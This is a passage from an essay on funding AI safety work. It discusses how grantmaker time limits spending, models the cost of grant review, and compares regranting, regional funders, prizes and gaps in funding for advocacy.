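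If 1 percent of the $144 billion went to AI safety, it would receive $1.4 billion, more than three quarters of what all the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. Nobody knows whether the figure will be 1 percent, 10 percent or almost nothing. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) describes charities in global health and animal welfare that hope for some of the money. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Canelakes adds that the company's fund has no timetable for paying out, and that employees can leave shares indefinitely in donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no annual payout requirement. The estimate fell by $12 billion in four days as the share price dropped.

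### Why some of the money waits

Grantmakers look for projects, investigate them and recommend grants. When Coefficient Giving was hiring grantmakers in spring 2026, it expected each to direct more than $30 million in grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. It said that with one fewer grantmaker, that money would usually sit in an account for another year. A former grantmaker there estimated in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide were doing this work full time for AI safety. If that is still true, each is responsible for an average of $31 million to $62 million of the money expected in 2026.

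The best evidence that a shortage of staff limited grantmaking comes from Coefficient Giving's technical safety team, which roughly tripled in size over a year. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and the team thought the impact per dollar stayed about the same. If good projects had been running out, the additional grants should have been worse. However, the team was judging its own grants and was trying to recruit.

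The writer Scott Alexander, who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to reconcile with what he saw. He named five organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, that he thought could use an extra $10 million well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people for a month or two, and they move millions of dollars to organizations that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

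Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving replied that a good organization can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want other funders so that it doesn't depend on one. It may be able to use more money, but less well than other applicants could. Or it may be waiting because nobody has time to look at it. He also said that most of the new staff's time would go into working out what the field needs and persuading people to found it, which takes far more time per dollar than answering applications.

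The last of those reasons supports much of Alexander's point, since a quick decision about a well-known organization would shorten the queue. Coefficient Giving has since moved toward quicker decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its investigator, and the funder approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. In September, Coefficient Giving still described staff time as its main constraint. According to Manifund, its careers page listed no open roles in mid-October. It might have filled its posts, or it might have had too few managers to take on more people, a problem Muehlhauser had mentioned in the spring.

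A funder that is short of staff tends to make fewer, larger grants. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants above $20 million for reducing catastrophic risks date from 2026. It closed an open call for AI governance proposals so that staff could concentrate on creating new organizations, and its programme for founders starts at $200,000, more than WhiteBox asked for in 2024. It still makes small grants, some as low as $12,000, and has an open call for training programmes and shared offices. But a team that is cheap because it is small now has more difficulty getting funders to consider it.

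### What an hour of review costs

Gergő Gáspár had written about local AI safety groups, and Vasco Grilo asked him on the Effective Altruism Forum whether they produced more quality-adjusted research years per dollar than BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses. Gáspár thought the best groups might, but doubted that anyone had checked rigorously. He added that a funder might reasonably prefer to give BlueDot more money, even at somewhat lower cost-effectiveness, than to spend time evaluating ten local groups.

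Grilo answered that the funder's time is simply another cost:

true cost-effectiveness = impact ÷ (money + cost of evaluation time)

Dividing top and bottom by the money gives a more useful version:

true cost-effectiveness = (impact ÷ money) ÷ (1 + cost of evaluation time ÷ money)

If reviewing a grant costs as much as the grant itself, the grant is half as cost-effective as it seems. Small grants usually take more evaluation time per dollar, so they have to achieve more per dollar to be worth making.

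The formula requires a dollar value for an hour of a grantmaker's time. Salary is the smaller part of that value, because each hour spent on one proposal also delays other grants. Suppose that a grantmaker moves $30 million a year in 1,800 working hours, and that a year's delay reduces a grant's value by 20 percent, the same rate the Center for AI Safety used for research.

$30 million ÷ 1,800 hours = about $16,700 an hour

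$16,700 × 20% = about $3,300 lost for each hour of review

$3,300 × 40 hours = about $133,000 for a 40-hour review

The full cost of the hypothetical Berkeley team is $1.5 million a year, and that of the cheaper team is $900,000, including its unpaid mentoring. Each team produces six attributable outcomes.

| | Cost before review | Cost with a 40-hour review | Multiple of original cost |
|---|---|---|---|
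| Berkeley team | $1.5 million | $1.63 million | 1.09 |
| Cheaper team | $900,000 | $1.03 million | 1.15 |
| A grant of $60,000 | $60,000 | $193,000 | 3.2 |

Reviewing a team in a cheaper city takes roughly as long as reviewing one in Berkeley, and the review hardly affects the comparison when both budgets are large. Counting the review raises the break-even ratio between the two teams only from 0.60 to 0.63. But it raises the cost of the $60,000 grant to over three times its face value, so that grant has to achieve about three times as much per dollar granted as the Berkeley team. Review time can therefore make a reading group or a three-month pilot not worth funding.

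These numbers depend heavily on both assumptions. If the grantmaker gives out $100 million a year, the high end of what Coefficient Giving thought plausible for a new grantmaker, a 40-hour review costs about $444,000 and the break-even ratio rises to 0.69. If the money loses no value by waiting, the review costs only the grantmaker's pay, perhaps $4,000. Coefficient Giving believes that money now is worth more to organizations than money in two years because they need time to hire and plan, but it doesn't say how much more. Someone who expects transformative AI within a few years would use a rate well above 20 percent.

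The same reasoning applies to the value of the money that a cheaper team saves. The cheaper team spends $750,000 a year less than the Berkeley team, excluding the unpaid mentoring. If the funder's staff need a year to find another use for that money, it is worth $600,000 at the 20 percent rate, and if they need three years it is worth $384,000. The saving is worthless only if nobody ever spends it well. Low costs therefore still matter even if the fifth premise is partly false.

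### Regranting and other ways to decide

Funders could spend less time on small grants. To keep the cost of a review below 10 percent of a $60,000 grant, a grantmaker with these numbers would have to decide in under two hours. BlueDot, which now makes grants as well as running courses, comes close to this. It has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200, according to Manifund. Applying for its smallest grants takes about 15 minutes, and BlueDot decides on them in five days on average. Funders who decide quickly will fund more projects that fail, but for grants this small, those failures may cost less than careful reviews would.

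Regranting lowers the cost of review further by giving the decision to someone whose time is less scarce. A regrantor, who usually has another job, gets a budget and decides alone how to give it away. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026) reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, an average of about $154,000 each. A regrantor who spends 100 hours a year on this gives away about $1,500 per hour. Under the same assumption about delay, an hour of review costs about $300 instead of $3,300, plus the value of what the regrantor would otherwise have done with that hour. A ten-hour review then adds around 5 percent to the cost of a $60,000 grant, before counting the value of the regrantor's time.

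Suppose a large funder wants to give ten groups $60,000 each. If it spends 40 hours reviewing each group, the total cost, including the funder's time, is $1.93 million. If it instead spends 40 hours choosing one regrantor and gives them the $600,000, the cost is $733,000 plus the regrantor's time.

Regrantors may also know things that a distant professional grantmaker doesn't. Manifund argues that any grantmaker's view is limited by personal contacts, location and expertise, so many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional's last $100,000. This should be especially true far from the hubs. Somebody who has taught in Manila for years can tell which students finish what they start, whereas a grantmaker in San Francisco would have to judge this from a form and a video call. Renan Araujo's first grant to WhiteBox and Austin Chen's grant to the Belgrade office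 were each decided by one person.

Manifund's evidence that regranting works is weaker than its argument. Its main example is Timaeus, which got its first $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023. Timaeus later merged with the research organization Resolution and so shared in a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treats the early grants like shares in a start-up and values them at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all regranting. But this valuation measures how much money Timaeus attracted, which is an input, and Manifund chose the example after it knew how Timaeus had turned out. When a few organizations produce most of the value, almost any list of 2023 grants might contain one such success.

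Regranting doesn't automatically reach cheaper places either. Many of Manifund's best regrantors have been employees of AI companies, who mostly live in the hubs and know people there. A funder who wants local knowledge of Belgrade has to find a regrantor there. In a small community, the regrantor will probably know every applicant and may be a friend or former colleague of several. Publishing each grant with its reasons, as Manifund does, makes favoritism easier to notice.

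Regional funders offer a middle way. The Astralis Foundation concentrates on AI safety work in Europe and Asia, and its grantees include the Singapore AI Safety Hub, but it doesn't accept unsolicited applications. The GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin does, and in September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to it over three to seven years. It asks for a CV and a proposal of one to three pages, and aims to respond within 21 days, which is fast for the field. Good projects often wait three to six months for a decision, according to *We need unhobbled donors* (2026), an essay by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications.

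Larger and longer grants reduce the cost of review without requiring a new institution. A group that gets $60,000 a year for three years after a single review costs $313,000 in total, including the review. That is 1.7 times the money it receives, compared with 3.2 times if it has to reapply each year. The main disadvantage is that the funder commits more money before seeing results, though one year's results from a small training programme are weak evidence anyway. Low salaries also make a grant last longer. A $1.5 million grant funds the Berkeley team for one year, or the cheaper team, which spends $750,000 a year, for two. If the cheaper team needs a review only every second year, the break-even ratio drops back to 0.59.

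Funders can also share what they learn. *We're building grantmaking.ai public funding infrastructure* points out that every funder currently maps the same field separately, and every applicant tells each of them the same story. If ten funders shared one good evaluation of a group in Warsaw, each would bear only a tenth of the work of reviewing it, but the same mistakes could mislead all ten.

Prizes avoid most of the work of choosing teams in advance, because the funder pays whoever achieves the result. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for the first private crewed spacecraft to fly twice within two weeks, and 26 teams together spent more than $100 million trying to win. A prize suits low-cost teams in one respect, since it pays a team in Manila as much as one in Berkeley. But the team has to support itself until it wins, which is easier with savings or wealthy backers. Also, few outcomes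 in AI safety are as easy to verify as a spaceflight.

### Where money is still short

grantmaking.ai's $1 million round in 2026 suggests that small projects can lack money even after someone has reviewed them. The round received 581 applications, of which reviewers endorsed 91. It funded 33 projects at an average of about $30,000, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. Funding those 58 at the same average would have taken about $1.8 million, roughly a thousandth of what the field's funders expect to give this year. The volunteer reviewers may, however, have a lower bar than Coefficient Giving.

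Meanwhile, one of the main funders of small projects cut its grants sharply. The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for WhiteBox's second cohort, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, expects to give about $4 million this year.

Advocacy is short of money for legal reasons. Most American charities can do only limited lobbying. Nonprofits known as 501(c)(4)s can lobby freely, but gifts to them aren't tax-deductible and large foundations can rarely fund them. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that individuals willing to give up the deduction can therefore have an unusually large effect. It also argues that watchdogs need money from people with no stake in the companies they watch, and says that METR can't take money from the OpenAI Foundation. Astralis refuses money from major AI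 companies and their employees. Much of the money expected in the coming years will be of little use to such groups, because it will come from AI companies and their staff.

Policy groups outside the United States can also find it harder to raise money. By early 2025, Coefficient Giving's main donor had stopped funding several kinds of work, including the work of many foreign think tanks that were wary of seeming influenced by an American funder. A policy group in Paris or Warsaw that needs European money to be credible may find little of it, even if funders in San Francisco have plenty. If that group saves $100,000 on salaries, it can pay for another year of a colleague's work.

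The same is true of individual donors. Someone who gives $50,000 a year has no reserve of unspent money, so a dollar saved on one grant can go to another immediately. Their time is also less scarce than a grantmaker's. If choosing well takes 40 hours that they would otherwise have spent on leisure, AI safety loses nothing. They are therefore well placed to look for small, inexpensive groups in cities they know.

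Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, now cares less about savings on pay and encourages its strongest grantees to ask for bigger budgets, including higher salaries to compete for top talent. This is sensible if a slightly better researcher is worth much more than the extra pay, but it may draw good people from cheaper cities into the hubs. New donors may also prefer organizations that can grow quickly. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* (2026) recommends a costed plan for growth and favors organizations that could absorb two or three times as much money next year. A team of five in Belgrade could triple in size for less money than a team of five in Berkeley, if it could find ten more good people.

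Low costs also protect an organization if funding disappears. When FTX was funding AI safety in 2022, people left their jobs to start organizations, and a few months later they were competing with many more applicants for about as much money as there had been before. Anthropic's wealth is in shares that could fall, and its founders can change their minds. A reserve of $500,000 would pay the staff of the cheaper invented team for a year, but the Berkeley team's staff for less than five months.
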